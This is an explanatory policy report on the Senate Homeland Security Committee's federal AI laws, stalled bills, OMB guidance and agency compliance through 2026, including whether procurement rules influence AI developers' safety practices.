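# The Senate Homeland Security Committee and federal AI: what its laws changed and what they leave out

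## What the committee controls and the AI laws it produced, 2019 to 2022

The Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs (HSGAC, or "the committee") oversees how US federal agencies organize, hire, keep records and spend. Since 2019 it has written most of the Senate's legislation on how those agencies buy and use artificial intelligence. Three of its AI bills became law between December 2020 and December 2022, the first under a Republican chair, Ron Johnson of Wisconsin, and the other two under a Democrat, Gary Peters of Michigan. The three laws govern the government's own conduct and don't regulate how private companies build or test models, mostly because of how the Senate divides work among its committees.

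### Which bills reach the committee

Senate rules give the committee a list of subjects, which it reprints in *Full Committee and Subcommittee Jurisdictions for the 119th Congress*. The list includes the federal civil service, government information, the organization of the executive branch, and the Department of Homeland Security except for some large parts (the Coast Guard, airport security, and most of immigration). The committee must also study the efficiency and effectiveness of every agency. Procurement, which matters most for AI, is not on the formal list, but the committee treats it as part of running the government. Its 2012 web page, *Jurisdiction and Rules*, includes government contracting among its responsibilities.

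Bills on private-sector AI mostly go to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation, whose subjects include interstate commerce, consumer products, technology policy and standards, according to the *United States Senate Manual, 116th Congress*. Under the rule described in Oleszek's *Committee Jurisdiction and Referral in the Senate* (2021), a bill goes to the one committee whose subject "predominates" in the text, which usually means the subject it covers at greatest length. The Senate parliamentarian, a nonpartisan official, makes most of these decisions. A bill making every AI developer test its models would therefore probably go to Commerce, while a bill making agencies test the AI they buy would go to Homeland Security. Commerce handled the Future of AI Innovation Act, a 2024 bill on AI safety and standards that SIIA, a software trade association, endorsed. But as of June 2025,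 Congress had enacted no broad authority to regulate AI, only narrower provisions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

The committee can investigate far more than it can legislate on. Its funding resolution lets it investigate government contracts and the companies that hold them, examine the records of any corporation, and issue subpoenas. It could question an AI company under oath but still have trouble getting a bill to regulate that company referred to it. The committee also shares with the Budget Committee the vetting of nominees to run the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that issues binding instructions to agencies. This gives it useful leverage because most of the duties in the three AI laws fall on OMB.

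### From bill to law

After a senator introduces a bill, the parliamentarian refers it to the committee. The committee can amend the bill and vote to report it, meaning send it to the full Senate, usually with a written explanation. Reporting only puts the bill on a calendar. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2012), a bill reaches the Senate floor only if senators agree to a motion to take it up, typically from the majority leader, or if nobody objects to a request for unanimous consent. The House must pass the same text and the president must sign it. A bill that is unfinished when the two-year Congress ends expires. The guide's 2025 edition cautions that many bills do not follow this sequence, and two of the committee's three AI laws did not.

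The committee's bills, if enacted, become statutes, which bind agencies until Congress repeals them or a sunset clause (a built-in expiry date) ends them. An executive order, which is a president's directive to agencies, also binds them, but the next president can revoke it alone. An OMB memorandum details how agencies must carry out a statute or an order, and OMB can replace it without asking Congress. Much of the committee's AI work has been codification, which means putting requirements from orders and memoranda into statute so that a new president cannot revoke them alone.

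### The AI in Government Act of 2020

Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat who did not sit on the committee, introduced S. 1363 in May 2019 with Republicans Rob Portman and Cory Gardner and Democrat Kamala Harris. Portman and Peters offered a rewritten version in committee, and members approved it by voice vote that November. The committee explained in its report, *AI in Government Act of 2019* (2020), that it wanted to codify and expand the American AI Initiative, which President Trump had started by executive order in February 2019, so that the work would continue. The bill's centerpiece was an AI Center of Excellence, which the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central buying and property agency, had opened in response to the bill in October 2019, before the committee voted.

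The bill never passed on its own. Congress put a version of it into a year-end spending package, and the U.S. Congress' *AI in Government Act of 2020* became law on December 27, 2020. It has three working parts:

- GSA must run the center, which brings agencies and outside experts together, publishes information on agency AI projects and advises on purchases.
- OMB must send every agency a memorandum within 270 days, after publishing a draft for comment within 180. The memorandum must cover buying and using AI, removing barriers to its use, and finding and reducing discriminatory effects. Each agency then has 180 days to post a plan for following it, or a written statement that it neither uses AI nor expects to.
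- The Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency, must define an AI job category within 18 months and forecast how many such staff each agency will need.

The U.S. Senate's *AI in Government Act of 2019* (2020), in the version the committee reported, would have kept the center for ten years and required GSA to brief the committee on it annually. The enacted law dropped the briefings and limited the center to five years, so the center's statutory basis lapsed on December 27, 2025. OMB's duty to update its guidance memorandum every two years lasts longer, for a decade.

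Nothing in the act exempts the Defense Department or the intelligence agencies. The two later laws are less sweeping.

### The AI Training Act

The second law is the narrowest. Peters and Portman introduced S. 2551 on July 29, 2021, and the committee approved it six days later. In its report on the bill (2021), the committee relied on the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an advisory body that Congress had created. The commission had warned that agencies that depend on contractors for all their digital expertise lose the ability to judge what the contractors are selling. The Congressional Budget Office estimated the cost at about $2 million a year.

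Schatz asked for unanimous consent to pass the AI Training Act on December 17, 2021, and the *Congressional Record* for that day shows no objection. According to Congress Docket's tracking page, *AI Training Act*, the House passed the bill 393 to 29 in September 2022. President Biden signed it on October 17. It is the only one of the three to become law as a standalone bill.

The *Artificial Intelligence Training for the Acquisition Workforce Act* (2022) gave OMB one year to provide a training program and requires OMB to offer it at least annually. The audience includes contracting officers, program managers, engineers who test systems, logistics staff and cost estimators. The course must cover how AI works, what it can do for the government, its risks (Congress named two, discrimination and privacy) and ways to reduce them. OMB must update the content every two years and have some way to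 measure participation. The act does not require anyone to attend, and employees who skip the course can still buy AI.

### The Advancing American AI Act

The third law covers the most, and secondary accounts describe it least accurately. Peters and Portman introduced it as S. 1353 in April 2021, and the committee approved it in May. The bill tracker LegiScan's record, *Advancing American AI Act*, lists no action for the next nineteen months. Peters filed the written report on December 19, 2022, and the standalone bill went no further. Congress Docket links S. 1353 to the annual defense authorization act, which became law four days later with the AI provisions in sections 7221 to 7228.

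The inventories have had the most public effect. They began with Executive Order 13960, which Trump signed in December 2020. The order set out nine principles for trustworthy AI in government and told agencies to list their AI uses every year, publish the list, flag any use that conflicted with the principles and plan a remedy. The *Advancing American Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022) codified the list. It gave OMB 60 days to start requiring each agency to keep an inventory of current and planned uses, share it with other agencies and publish it where practicable. The act's inventory section leaves out the duty to check each use against the principles, which OMB need only "consider" when it writes its guidance. The act also covers independent regulatory agencies, which the order had exempted.

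Congress gave OMB a year to develop "an initial means" of ensuring that AI contracts follow OMB's guidance, protect privacy and civil rights, settle who owns the data, and address the security of training data and algorithms against tampering. The law did not set any contract terms itself, so what vendors had to accept depended on later OMB decisions. This time the committee did get regular briefings, quarterly until OMB had a first version in place and annually after that.

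OMB also had to pick four new uses of AI for pilot projects that link data across agencies, with at least one in supply chains and logistics and one in areas such as fraud detection or grant compliance. Agencies running the pilots must evaluate the risks and write a plan to reduce them, covering poor performance, bad data, weak testing and manipulation by outsiders. The act has no equivalent requirement for the hundreds of other AI systems in government, though it gave the Department of Homeland Security 180 days to write its own policies on buying and using AI, with attention to risk.

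Other provisions make buying easier. One raises the ceiling on a fast-track program for innovative commercial products from $10 million to $25 million. Much of the act is about getting agencies to use more AI. Its first stated purpose is to encourage AI programs that make the country more competitive, and it attaches protections for privacy and civil rights to the goal of wider adoption.

The Defense Department is exempt from the inventories but not from the other provisions, while the intelligence agencies are exempt from everything. The definition of an "artificial intelligence system" also leaves out "any common commercial product within which artificial intelligence is embedded," and gives a word processor and a map application as examples. This exclusion was sensible in 2022, when it spared agencies paperwork over spell-checkers, but it looks worse now that office software includes a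 capable AI assistant. A chatbot that an agency buys separately is presumably covered, while much the same model inside a word processor may not be. The exclusion most affects the contract provisions, which use the defined term. The inventory section refers instead to "use cases" of artificial intelligence, so agencies cannot rely on the exclusion as easily there. A 2026 House bill listed on Bill Sponsor, a bill-tracking site, repeats the exclusion, including the word processor example.

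Executive action later created the post of Chief AI Officer, which some summaries wrongly credit to the act. The act's text mentions chief information officers, data officers, privacy officers and procurement officers, but no AI officer.

| Provision | Exemptions in the text | End date |
|---|---|---|
| AI Center of Excellence (2020 act) | None | December 27, 2025 |
| OMB guidance and agency plans (2020 act) | None | Updates every two years for ten years |
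| Acquisition training (AI Training Act) | Defense Department, National Nuclear Security Administration | October 17, 2032 |
| Contract terms (Advancing American AI Act) | Intelligence agencies, common commercial products | December 23, 2027 |
| Use case inventories (Advancing American AI Act) | Defense Department, intelligence agencies | After five years, around the start of 2028 |
| Four pilots (Advancing American AI Act) | Intelligence agencies | December 23, 2027 |

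Congress gave no reasons for these exemptions in the statutes, but they follow the Senate's division of subjects among its committees fairly closely. The Defense Department and military nuclear matters belong to the Armed Services Committee, and the spy agencies to the Select Committee on Intelligence. Oleszek describes a rule that lets any senator object on the floor to a committee amendment that strays well outside the committee's subjects. A committee that wants its bills to advance therefore has good reason to avoid subjects that belong to other committees. The exemptions leave some of the most consequential government uses of AI, in weapons and surveillance, outside much of the committee's legislation.

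### Riding on larger bills

Two of the three laws passed as part of larger bills because Senate floor time was scarce, not because of opposition. The committee approved the first bill by voice vote, and the one AI bill that got a recorded House vote won more than 90 percent of the votes. Senate leaders have little floor time for a bill about agency paperwork, but the defense act passes nearly every year and the government needs spending bills to stay open. Negotiators can add a finished, inexpensive, bipartisan text to one of these bills near the end of their talks.

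That gives the committee real influence over a provision's wording but little over whether it becomes law. The committee can decide what a federal AI inventory should contain, but whether that provision is enacted, and in what form, depends on party leaders and the committees that manage the larger bills. By the time the 2020 act passed, the center had lost half its planned life and the committee had lost its annual briefings. An important negotiator who objects to a provision can also get it dropped without a vote, which tends to favor mild bills. All three laws are mild. None penalizes a missed deadline, and the Congressional Budget Office expected the two with cost estimates in their committee reports to cost about $2 million a year each.

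This dependence is a recurring problem because the provisions have sunset dates. The contract and pilot provisions end in December 2027 and the inventory requirement ends soon after, so it will be up to the Congress that meets in January 2027, when Democrats take over the Senate, to renew them. Renewal may well require another defense act.

### What agencies had done by late 2022

While Congress was finishing the third law, three Stanford researchers checked whether the government had carried out the first, the AI in Government Act, and Trump's two AI orders (the 2019 order on AI leadership and Executive Order 13960). Their white paper, Stanford HAI's *Implementation Challenges to Three Pillars of America's AI Strategy* (2022), came out on December 20, three days before the defense act became law. *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance* (Lawrence, Cui and Ho, 2023) is the fuller version.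 The researchers listed every requirement that the AI in Government Act and the two orders placed on officials, 45 in all. Between late October and mid-November 2022, they searched public sources for evidence that each had been met, giving agencies the benefit of the doubt where the wording was vague.

The paper could confirm compliance in about 27 percent of the 45 cases. It prints this as 11 of 45, but its other two counts, 7 missed and 26 unclear, leave 12. Both versions of the paper lead with a looser figure, under 40 percent. The 26 unclear cases deserve some caution because an agency could have complied without telling anyone, unless its duty was to publish something.

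By 2022, agencies had met none of the statute's four deadlines. The main item that Lawrence and colleagues could mark as complete was the GSA center, which GSA had opened more than a year before the act passed. Agencies did better on the deadlines in the executive orders. Four deadlines is a very small sample, and all four fell due under a new administration that had inherited the law. Still, there was little evidence that agencies would carry out a duty because Congress had enacted it.

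Lawrence and colleagues examined two publication requirements most closely, both from the executive orders. The 2019 order required agencies with regulatory powers to post plans for how they would approach regulating AI, separate from the plans required by the AI in Government Act. Of the 41 agencies that seemed to be covered, 5 had posted one. The Department of Energy's plan consisted of the word "None" in every section. The Department of Health and Human Services listed 11 statutes that gave it some authority over AI, so an agency that took the task seriously could complete it.

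Many inventories were also missing. Of 220 agencies and sub-agencies, the researchers found that 168 had no published inventory, either of their own or within a parent agency's. That figure overstates the failure, because a small agency may use no AI, and such agencies had not been told whether to file a blank inventory. The 37 large parent agencies are a fairer test, and 21 of them had published nothing. Even on the count most favorable to the agencies, the share without an inventory was 47 percent, and some of the agencies without one demonstrably used machine learning.

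Lawrence and colleagues blamed thin expertise, weak leadership and vague instructions. They wanted future mandates to specify which agencies must comply, what counts as AI and how to interpret an agency's failure to report. Congress had solved that last problem in 2020 by requiring agencies without AI to say so in writing, but it did not extend the requirement to the inventories in 2022.

The delay in OMB's guidance was the most damaging gap because so many other requirements depended on it. The memorandum was due in the autumn of 2021. It was still missing in November 2022, and in May 2023 the White House was promising a draft for that summer. Under the act, the agencies' plans were due 180 days after OMB issued the memorandum, so OMB's delay also postponed their deadline, although Lawrence and colleagues count the plans as a separate missed deadline. The third law required a means of controlling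 AI contracts by December 2023, and this had to align with the same guidance. OMB issued the final memorandum in March 2024, about two and a half years late.

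## Which federal AI rules survived a change of president, 2023 to 2026

In March 2024, OMB finally issued its guidance, memorandum M-24-10, which went well beyond what Congress had asked for in 2020. *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* was based on two of the committee's laws and on Executive Order 14110, which President Biden had signed in October 2023. The memorandum's two most important additions, which neither law mentions, were requirements that every agency name a Chief AI Officer responsible for its use of AI and follow minimum risk practices, such as testing and monitoring, for any AI that affected people's rights or safety. Agencies had until December 1, 2024 to apply the practices, according to Biometric Update's *Federal departments, agencies issue plans to implement OMB AI policy*, and those that needed longer had to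 ask by mid-October.

A new president could undo both additions without Congress. The committee approved three bills that would have prevented this, but none became law.

### Three bills that stalled

Peters introduced two of the three before Biden signed the order. The Transparent Automated Governance Act (S. 1865) would have required OMB to direct agencies to tell people when they were dealing with certain automated systems, or when an agency had used one in a critical decision about them. People who thought such a decision was wrong could have appealed to a human reviewer, according to *Senate Report 118-89*. The committee approved the bill 10 to 1 on June 14, 2023, the trade publication MeriTalk reported. Members also changed a requirement that OMB consult other agencies when writing the guidance into a suggestion, according to GovExec's *House lawmakers join push for agencies to disclose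 public-impacting AI uses* (2024).

The AI LEAD Act (S. 2293) would have given each agency a Chief AI Officer, a written AI strategy and an internal governance board, and created a council of these officers across government. Republican John Cornyn cosponsored it, and the committee approved it 10 to 2 on July 26, 2023. Rand Paul of Kentucky, the committee's senior Republican, said it seemed like a good idea "on the surface" but objected to giving agencies new money for the posts, MeriTalk reported. He proposed that the law expire after two years, but members rejected his amendment and kept the bill's five-year limit, so the requirements would have been temporary even if enacted.

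The PREPARED for AI Act (S. 4495), which Peters introduced in June 2024 with Republican Thom Tillis, was much more ambitious. The committee described how it would work in its report, *Promoting Responsible Evaluation and Procurement to Advance Readiness for Enterprise-wide Deployment (PREPARED)* (2024). An agency that wanted software to help decide disability claims, for example, would first need a Chief AI Officer and, if it was a large agency, a governance board that its deputy head helped to lead. Agencies would have 120 days to put these in place before buying AI. The officer would then decide whether the use was high risk, using criteria that met a statutory minimum, and record the reasons on an OMB template.

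If the use was high risk, the vendor would have to document its data sources, how it had evaluated the system and any known limitations. The officer would judge whether that was enough. The contract would have to state the purpose and risks of the intended use, settle rights to government data, and explain how to test the system and report harmful outcomes. The agency would evaluate the system before deploying it and monitor it afterwards, and could change the risk label if testing justified it. Systems already in use would have 270 days to comply. The bill allowed exceptions and waivers from these steps, but it banned three uses: inferring emotions from facial features, social scoring, and sorting people by biometric data to act against them (with an exception for estimating age in child abuse investigations).

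The bill would also have set up two pilot programs to make buying easier. One would have let agencies buy commercial technology in three phases, through contracts of up to $25 million, so that vendors could show along the way that a product worked. The other would have funded research and prototypes up to $10 million, with follow-on contracts for projects that succeeded. IBM and the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, endorsed the bill, according to the committee's announcement, *Committee Passes Peters and Tillis Bipartisan Bill*.

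The committee approved the bill 8 to 3 on July 31, 2024. Paul, James Lankford and Rick Scott voted no, and the four absent Republicans registered their opposition by proxy, so every Republican on the committee opposed the bill even though it had a Republican cosponsor. They did not add a statement of their reasons to the report, but cost may have been one, given Paul's complaint about the AI LEAD Act. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that the bill would cost $86 million over five years, far more than the estimate of about $2 million a year for the earlier AI bills. The two pilots accounted for $77 million of that, and the policy and reporting duties, which include most of the safeguards, accounted for the other $9 million.

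None of the three bills got a floor vote. PREPARED failed mostly for lack of time, because Peters filed the report on December 16, 2024 and the Congress ended on January 3. The AI LEAD Act's written report came more than a year after the committee's vote, on September 10, 2024, according to GovInfo's *AI Leadership to Enable Accountable Deployment (AI LEAD) Act*. Lack of time can't explain the failure of the Transparent Automated Governance Act, which had been on the Senate calendar since August 2023, according to LegiScan's *Transparent Automated Governance Act* (2023). All three needed either unanimous consent, which Paul could block alone, or a place in a larger bill, which they never got. M-24-10 had probably also made them seem less urgent, since agencies were already appointing the officers that the AI LEAD Act would have required.

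### What the new administration kept

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025. Later that month he signed Executive Order 14179, which required OMB to revise M-24-10 and its companion memorandum on buying AI. In April OMB replaced M-24-10 with M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*. OMB kept the Chief AI Officers, the inventories and most of the minimum risk practices, including testing before use, impact assessments, monitoring and a way to appeal.

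The main change was in which systems the practices cover. Biden's OMB had applied them to AI that could "control or significantly influence" an outcome, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026). M-25-21 applies them to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for a decision with serious effects on rights or safety. An agency can more easily argue that a tool falls outside this definition if an employee makes the final decision.

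| Provision | What it rests on | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Use case inventories | Trump's 2020 order, then statute (2022) | In force; the statutory duty ends around the start of 2028 |
| OMB guidance on using AI | Statute (2020) | In force as M-25-21; next update due April 2027 |
| Contract terms | Statute (2022) for the duty, OMB memoranda for the terms | In force; the statutory duty ends December 2027 |
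| Procurement training | Statute (2022) | In force until October 2032 |
| AI Center of Excellence | Statute (2020), though GSA opened it in 2019 | Statutory authority lapsed December 2025 |
| Chief AI Officers | Biden's order and M-24-10, then M-25-21 | In force, with no statute |
| Minimum risk practices | Biden's order and M-24-10, then M-25-21 | In force, with no statute and a narrower scope |

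### How much the statutes mattered

The best evidence that the laws bind anyone is in OMB's instructions for the 2025 inventories, *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting*. OMB considered it impracticable for agencies to report every use of off-the-shelf AI separately, but told them that "to fulfill statutory obligations" these uses "cannot be omitted entirely." It listed 20 common uses, such as drafting documents and generating code, that agencies could certify together on a form and then publish. The list includes AI in word processors and map applications, so OMB evidently thought agencies had to inventory some uses despite the Advancing American AI Act's exclusion for common commercial products.

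So an administration that wanted less paperwork concluded that the law would not let it drop this part completely. The part that survived gives the public little detail. People learn that an agency uses AI to draft documents, but not necessarily which product it uses or for what. OMB had published the instructions in earlier years but stopped, so the news site FedScoop had to obtain them, as it reported in *The US government's annual tally of AI uses is on its way*.

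The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, provides a second piece of evidence for codifying. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists 94 government-wide AI requirements that were current in July 2025. Fifteen fall on OMB, and nine of those come from the committee's three laws. Biden's order had contained more than 100 requirements, but GAO's list draws on none of them directly. Those that remained had survived because the new administration reissued them.

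For the big items, though, the statutes can't take much of the credit. Trump's own 2020 order created the inventories and still requires them, so his return was never much of a threat to them. The AI in Government Act obliges OMB to keep its guidance up to date, but Executive Order 14179 had demanded new guidance anyway, and the act says little about how strict it must be. Chief AI Officers and risk practices had no statute behind them and lasted too. The AI Center of Excellence had one and lost its authority when the five years ran out. (GSA could presumably keep one going without a statute, as it did at first.)

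The new administration's preferences are a better predictor of which rules survived than whether Congress had put them into law. The evidence is limited to one transition and seven provisions, and the most informative case, in which an incoming president wants to abolish a major codified rule, hasn't come up yet. The closest case is reporting on commercial AI, where the statute held, but in a reduced form.

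Rules without a statute are also easier to weaken quietly. In September 2026 a new Department of Homeland Security directive on AI took effect that lets the department's Chief AI Officer waive any requirement in it, including its bans on improper large-scale surveillance and on predicting people's emotional state or future behavior. In FedScoop's *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (2026), Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology said that the officer can waive a ban without independent review or notice to Congress, and that the waivers have no expiry date. Waivers must still be consistent with law and government-wide policy, which Rachel Levinson-Waldman of the Brennan Center considered a weak limit. If PREPARED had passed, its ban on inferring emotions from faces would have been law, and a department official could not have waived it under an internal directive.

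### From paper to practice

The consolidated inventories grew from roughly 700 uses in 2023 to 2,133 in 2024. The 2025 list, which OMB published on April 14, 2026, has 3,611, about half of them deployed or in pilots, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026). That is 69 percent more than in 2024. Some reports, including GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026), give an increase of 105 percent because they start from an earlier 2024 tally of 1,757.

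Part of the increase comes from better reporting. NASA went from 18 listed uses to 425, and a spokeswoman told FedScoop that the agency had begun listing research projects it had previously left out (*Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*). Without NASA, the rise is about 50 percent. The totals are therefore a poor measure of how much AI the government uses, but they show that agencies now comply with a reporting duty that most large agencies neglected in 2022.

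Stanford HAI's *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates* (2025) found a similar improvement in planning. It covered 266 agencies, using public information up to October 2024. Among large agencies, 86 percent had either filed the plans that M-24-10 required or stated in writing whether they used AI, compared with 12 percent for the plans due under Trump's 2019 order. Agencies produced the plans that the AI in Government Act called for once they had guidance to follow and the White House was pressing for results. This suggests that White House attention did more than the statute, although the statute may have given the White House leverage.

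The same study found that many agencies had done the minimum. About 89 percent of the Chief AI Officers whom agencies had publicly named already held another job, typically chief information officer or chief data officer. About two-thirds of agencies had not asked Congress for money specifically for AI. Only 14 of the 42 agencies with plans described safeguards for generative AI.

In December 2023, GAO made 35 recommendations to 19 agencies to get them to fully carry out existing AI requirements. By July 2025, agencies had acted on four, and 16 of the 19 had implemented none. OMB declined to meet the auditors for GAO's 2025 follow-up review.

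By April 3, 2026, agencies had to apply the risk practices to every high-impact use of AI or stop using the system. FedScoop contacted 28 agencies for *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. The Department of Veterans Affairs had filled in the required information for all 90 of its deployed high-impact uses and had pulled back four others. The State Department had not described an appeal process for either of its two high-impact uses. Homeland Security, Justice, Commerce, Transportation, and Health and Human Services had posted no updated inventory and did not respond. Homeland Security's omission matters most because its high-impact uses include Mobile Fortify, an app that lets agents identify people by photographing them.

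M-25-21 lets a Chief AI Officer waive a risk practice for a particular system after making a written determination. The agency must then tell OMB within 30 days and publish a summary. FedScoop found almost no waivers. One of the few was at Los Alamos National Laboratory, for a document search tool that the Energy Department did not class as high-impact.

Agencies changed labels much more often. Around the deadline, the Energy Department reclassified two Microsoft Copilot tools as not high-impact, which exempted them from the practices. Brookings matched just over 1,000 uses across the 2024 and 2025 inventories and found that 175 had kept their higher-risk status and 32 had lost it, including nine law enforcement tools at the Justice Department. Agencies justified more than half of the downgrades by saying the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. They also listed 110 uses that OMB's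 rules presume to be high-impact but that they had decided were not. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden rules, told FedScoop that it would be much easier to ask whether AI is part of the decision at all. The Office of Personnel Management has since advised that AI used to support the evaluation of job applicants is probably not high-impact either, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026).

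Brookings found that more than 85 percent of the deployed uses that agencies did label high-impact lacked some of the required risk information. A blank field doesn't prove that an agency skipped the safeguard, and the figure may miss some of the April updates. Staffing is likely to make the problem worse. In October 2026 an IT official at the Agriculture Department said cuts made keeping a human in the loop "untenable" (Will, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*, 2026).

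### The committee under Rand Paul

Paul became chair in January 2025, and the committee's work on federal AI use slowed to very little. In July 2025 members approved 16 bills, on subjects such as lobbying disclosure and payments to dead people. None was about AI, going by the committee's announcement, *Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee Advances Legislation and Nominations*. (The announcement is undated, but LegiPlex, a bill tracker, gives July 30 for one of the votes.)

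Other senators kept proposing bills. Rick Scott's No Adversarial AI Act would bar agencies from using AI made by foreign adversaries, and Andy Kim's AI Talent Act would let agencies set up specialist hiring teams. In August 2026, the law firm Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), a selective list, still listed both as only introduced. The only AI law it shows Congress enacting since January 2025 deals with intimate images published without consent. A bill to prohibit certain AI models across the government went to the committee in July 2026, according to PolicySoup's *Prohibit the use of certain artificial intelligence models across the Federal Government* (2026).

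The only visible attempt to revive the stalled bills came from the House. In April, Rep. Lieu's office (2026) released a draft with a section named after the AI LEAD Act. The section provides for agency AI officers, a council and GAO reports.

Nobody appears to have moved to renew the provisions that start to expire in December 2027. The Steptoe list has no bill to extend the inventories or the contract provisions. It does include a House bill, the AI Training Extension Act, that would amend one of the committee's three laws, but that bill would expand the training program, which already runs until 2032. Congress could still put an extension in the annual defense authorization act, but if it waits for the one it passes in late 2027, it will have little time left before the first provisions expire.

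Agencies may keep publishing inventories even if the inventory requirement lapses, because Trump's 2020 order and M-25-21 both still require them. Agencies already cite a mix of authorities. The Environmental Protection Agency's *Artificial Intelligence Use Case Inventory* (2026) cites the Advancing American AI Act and the 2020 order. Independent regulators are less certain to continue because the 2020 order exempted them. The Federal Reserve Board's *AI Use Case Inventory* (2026) cites M-25-21 and the AI in Government Act.

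## Whether federal buying rules change how AI companies handle safety

Peters hoped that rules on what agencies buy would also change what AI companies sell to everyone else. Procurement was "a very effective way for us to think about AI regulation," he said in Nextgov/FCW's *Improving government capacity is key for AI deployment, experts tell Congress* (2024). There is little sign so far that this approach has worked. The government's rules for vendors mostly concern data, paperwork and political neutrality, and there is no well-documented case of an AI developer changing how it tests its models to meet them. The government's most forceful use of its buying power to influence a developer's safety policy was in the Defense Department's 2026 dispute with Anthropic, when it wanted the company to drop restrictions.

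### The theory and its conditions

In theory, a large buyer can change an industry by writing a requirement into its contracts. Sellers who want the business change their product to meet it. If keeping two versions costs more than keeping one, they sell the changed version to everyone, competitors copy it, and the requirement becomes an industry norm. The legal scholar Anu Bradford made a similar argument about European regulation in *The Brussels Effect* (2020), and stressed that the effect fails when a company can cheaply split its product by market. The theory had an obvious appeal for a committee that can write procurement rules but would probably see a bill regulating developers referred to the Commerce Committee.

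At a hearing on September 14, 2023, which the committee published as *Governing AI Through Acquisition and Procurement* (2024), Peters told witnesses that procurement policy gave the government "a unique opportunity to shape these standards" across the private sector. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, agreed that federal buying could set norms for AI development, and wanted vendors to disclose how they collect data and what risks their systems pose. William Roberts, who had run acquisition at the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, called the government the largest buyer in the world but warned that strong contract language isn't enough. In his experience, officials concentrated on whether a tool worked, and plans for using it responsibly sometimes took "a backseat."

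Deirdre Mulligan and Kenneth Bamberger argued in *Procurement as Policy* (2019) that an agency buying a machine learning system also adopts policy choices the vendor built into it, and should make those choices openly. This is a reason for agencies to buy carefully even if the vendor's other customers don't benefit.

Federal buying rules can change how AI companies handle safety only if the government is an important customer, its terms are specific, someone checks that vendors comply, and those that don't face consequences. The hearing exposed problems with several of these conditions. When Republican James Lankford asked the witnesses for a concise definition of responsible AI use, they paused for a long time. Rayid Ghani of Carnegie Mellon described police departments buying software to identify officers likely to use unjustified force. The departments' requests for bids covered whether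 people could log in and how often the system was running, but not whether it reduced shootings.

Vendors' claims are difficult to check even with a clear target. Devaki Raj, who co-founded the startup CrowdAI, said that government selection panels have little expertise in verifying them. Her company once built a model to find remote airstrips used by drug traffickers. The model found all of them, but it also flagged so many dirt roads that it got in the analysts' way. It would still have met the terms of a contract that specified only a detection rate.

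Paul did not oppose using contracts, but he doubted they could control AI when the two parties disagreed even about the First Amendment. He worried more about the government using AI to censor people.

### What the government has required of vendors

Section 7224(d) of the 2022 Advancing American AI Act left the contract terms to OMB, which issued three memoranda on buying AI between September 2024 and December 2025.

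| Rule | Main demands on vendors | Safety testing of the model itself? |
|---|---|---|
| Advancing American AI Act (2022) | Privacy, civil rights, data ownership and security, with terms left to OMB | No |
| M-24-18 (September 2024) | Data and privacy terms, documentation, cooperation with testing and monitoring of risky uses | Not as a general condition of sale, though agencies could ask for test evidence |
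| M-25-22 (April 2025) | Limits on training with government data, protection against lock-in, cooperation with the practices for high-impact AI | No, only testing tied to particular uses |
| M-26-04 (December 2025) | Documentation, a way to report problems, terms on truthfulness and neutrality | No |
| GSA clause (drafts of March and June 2026) | Data protection, intellectual property, disclosure | Not among its main subjects |

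An agency can test an AI system thoroughly for one job and learn little about the model underneath. Tests of software that sorts disability claims, for example, would show whether it makes more mistakes for some applicants than for others, but not whether the same model could help someone write malicious code. OMB's memoranda are mainly about problems with how a system does its particular job.

M-26-04 affects developers most directly because it specifically covers language models. It carries out a July 2025 executive order meant to ensure that models the government buys prioritize truthfulness and ideological neutrality. Vendors must provide documents such as an acceptable use policy and a model card, which is a developer's summary of how a model works and how it performed in tests. Leading developers already published most of this, so the requirement added little work for them. Under the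 order, a vendor that loses a contract for breaking the neutrality terms can be made to pay for removing its system. The government's clearest financial penalty therefore applies to political bias, and there is no comparable penalty for dangerous capabilities.

GSA tried to go further on March 6, 2026, when it proposed a standard clause for its schedule contracts, the pre-negotiated deals from which agencies across government buy. The draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), took its definition of an AI system from the committee's 2022 act. It covered data rights, disclosure, security and performance standards, according to Subject to Inquiry's *GSA AI Procurement Rules Would Introduce New Disclosure and Use Rights Requirements* (2026). The law firm Crowell & Moring warned in *AI for Government* (2026) that the clause would also have overridden a seller's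 own commercial terms on AI. Developers put many of their limits on use in those terms, so the clause could have weakened some safety restrictions.

Vendors objected, and GSA substantially rewrote the clause in June. The new version applies to large language models and focuses on safeguarding data. It exempts trade secrets and caps what vendors pay for removing a system, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026) lists "ethical" AI development among the clause's subjects, but that is much weaker than a required safety test. The clause was still a proposal on July 20, when Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026) described it in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*.

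The stalled PREPARED for AI Act would have given agencies more power over vendors. Under the bill as introduced, reproduced in AGORA's *PREPARED for AI Act* (2024), an agency could have suspended a high-risk system if its risks became unacceptable or if the vendor no longer followed the government's AI risk management framework. The bill thus combined a standard with a penalty, which buying rules would need in order to change how companies handle safety, although it still classified risk by use.

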